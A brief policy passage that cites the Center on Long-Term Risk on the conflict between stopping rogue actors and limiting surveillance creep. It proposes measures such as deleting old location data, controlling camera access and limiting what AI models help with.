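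The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks of extreme suffering, observes that stopping rogue actors and preventing surveillance from spreading to new purposes can seem to require contradictory approaches. Universal monitoring probably does put these two goals in conflict. But deleting old location data, controlling access to cameras and limiting what AI models will help with all make serious misuse harder without watching more people's daily lives, so governments could adopt these measures before resolving that conflict.
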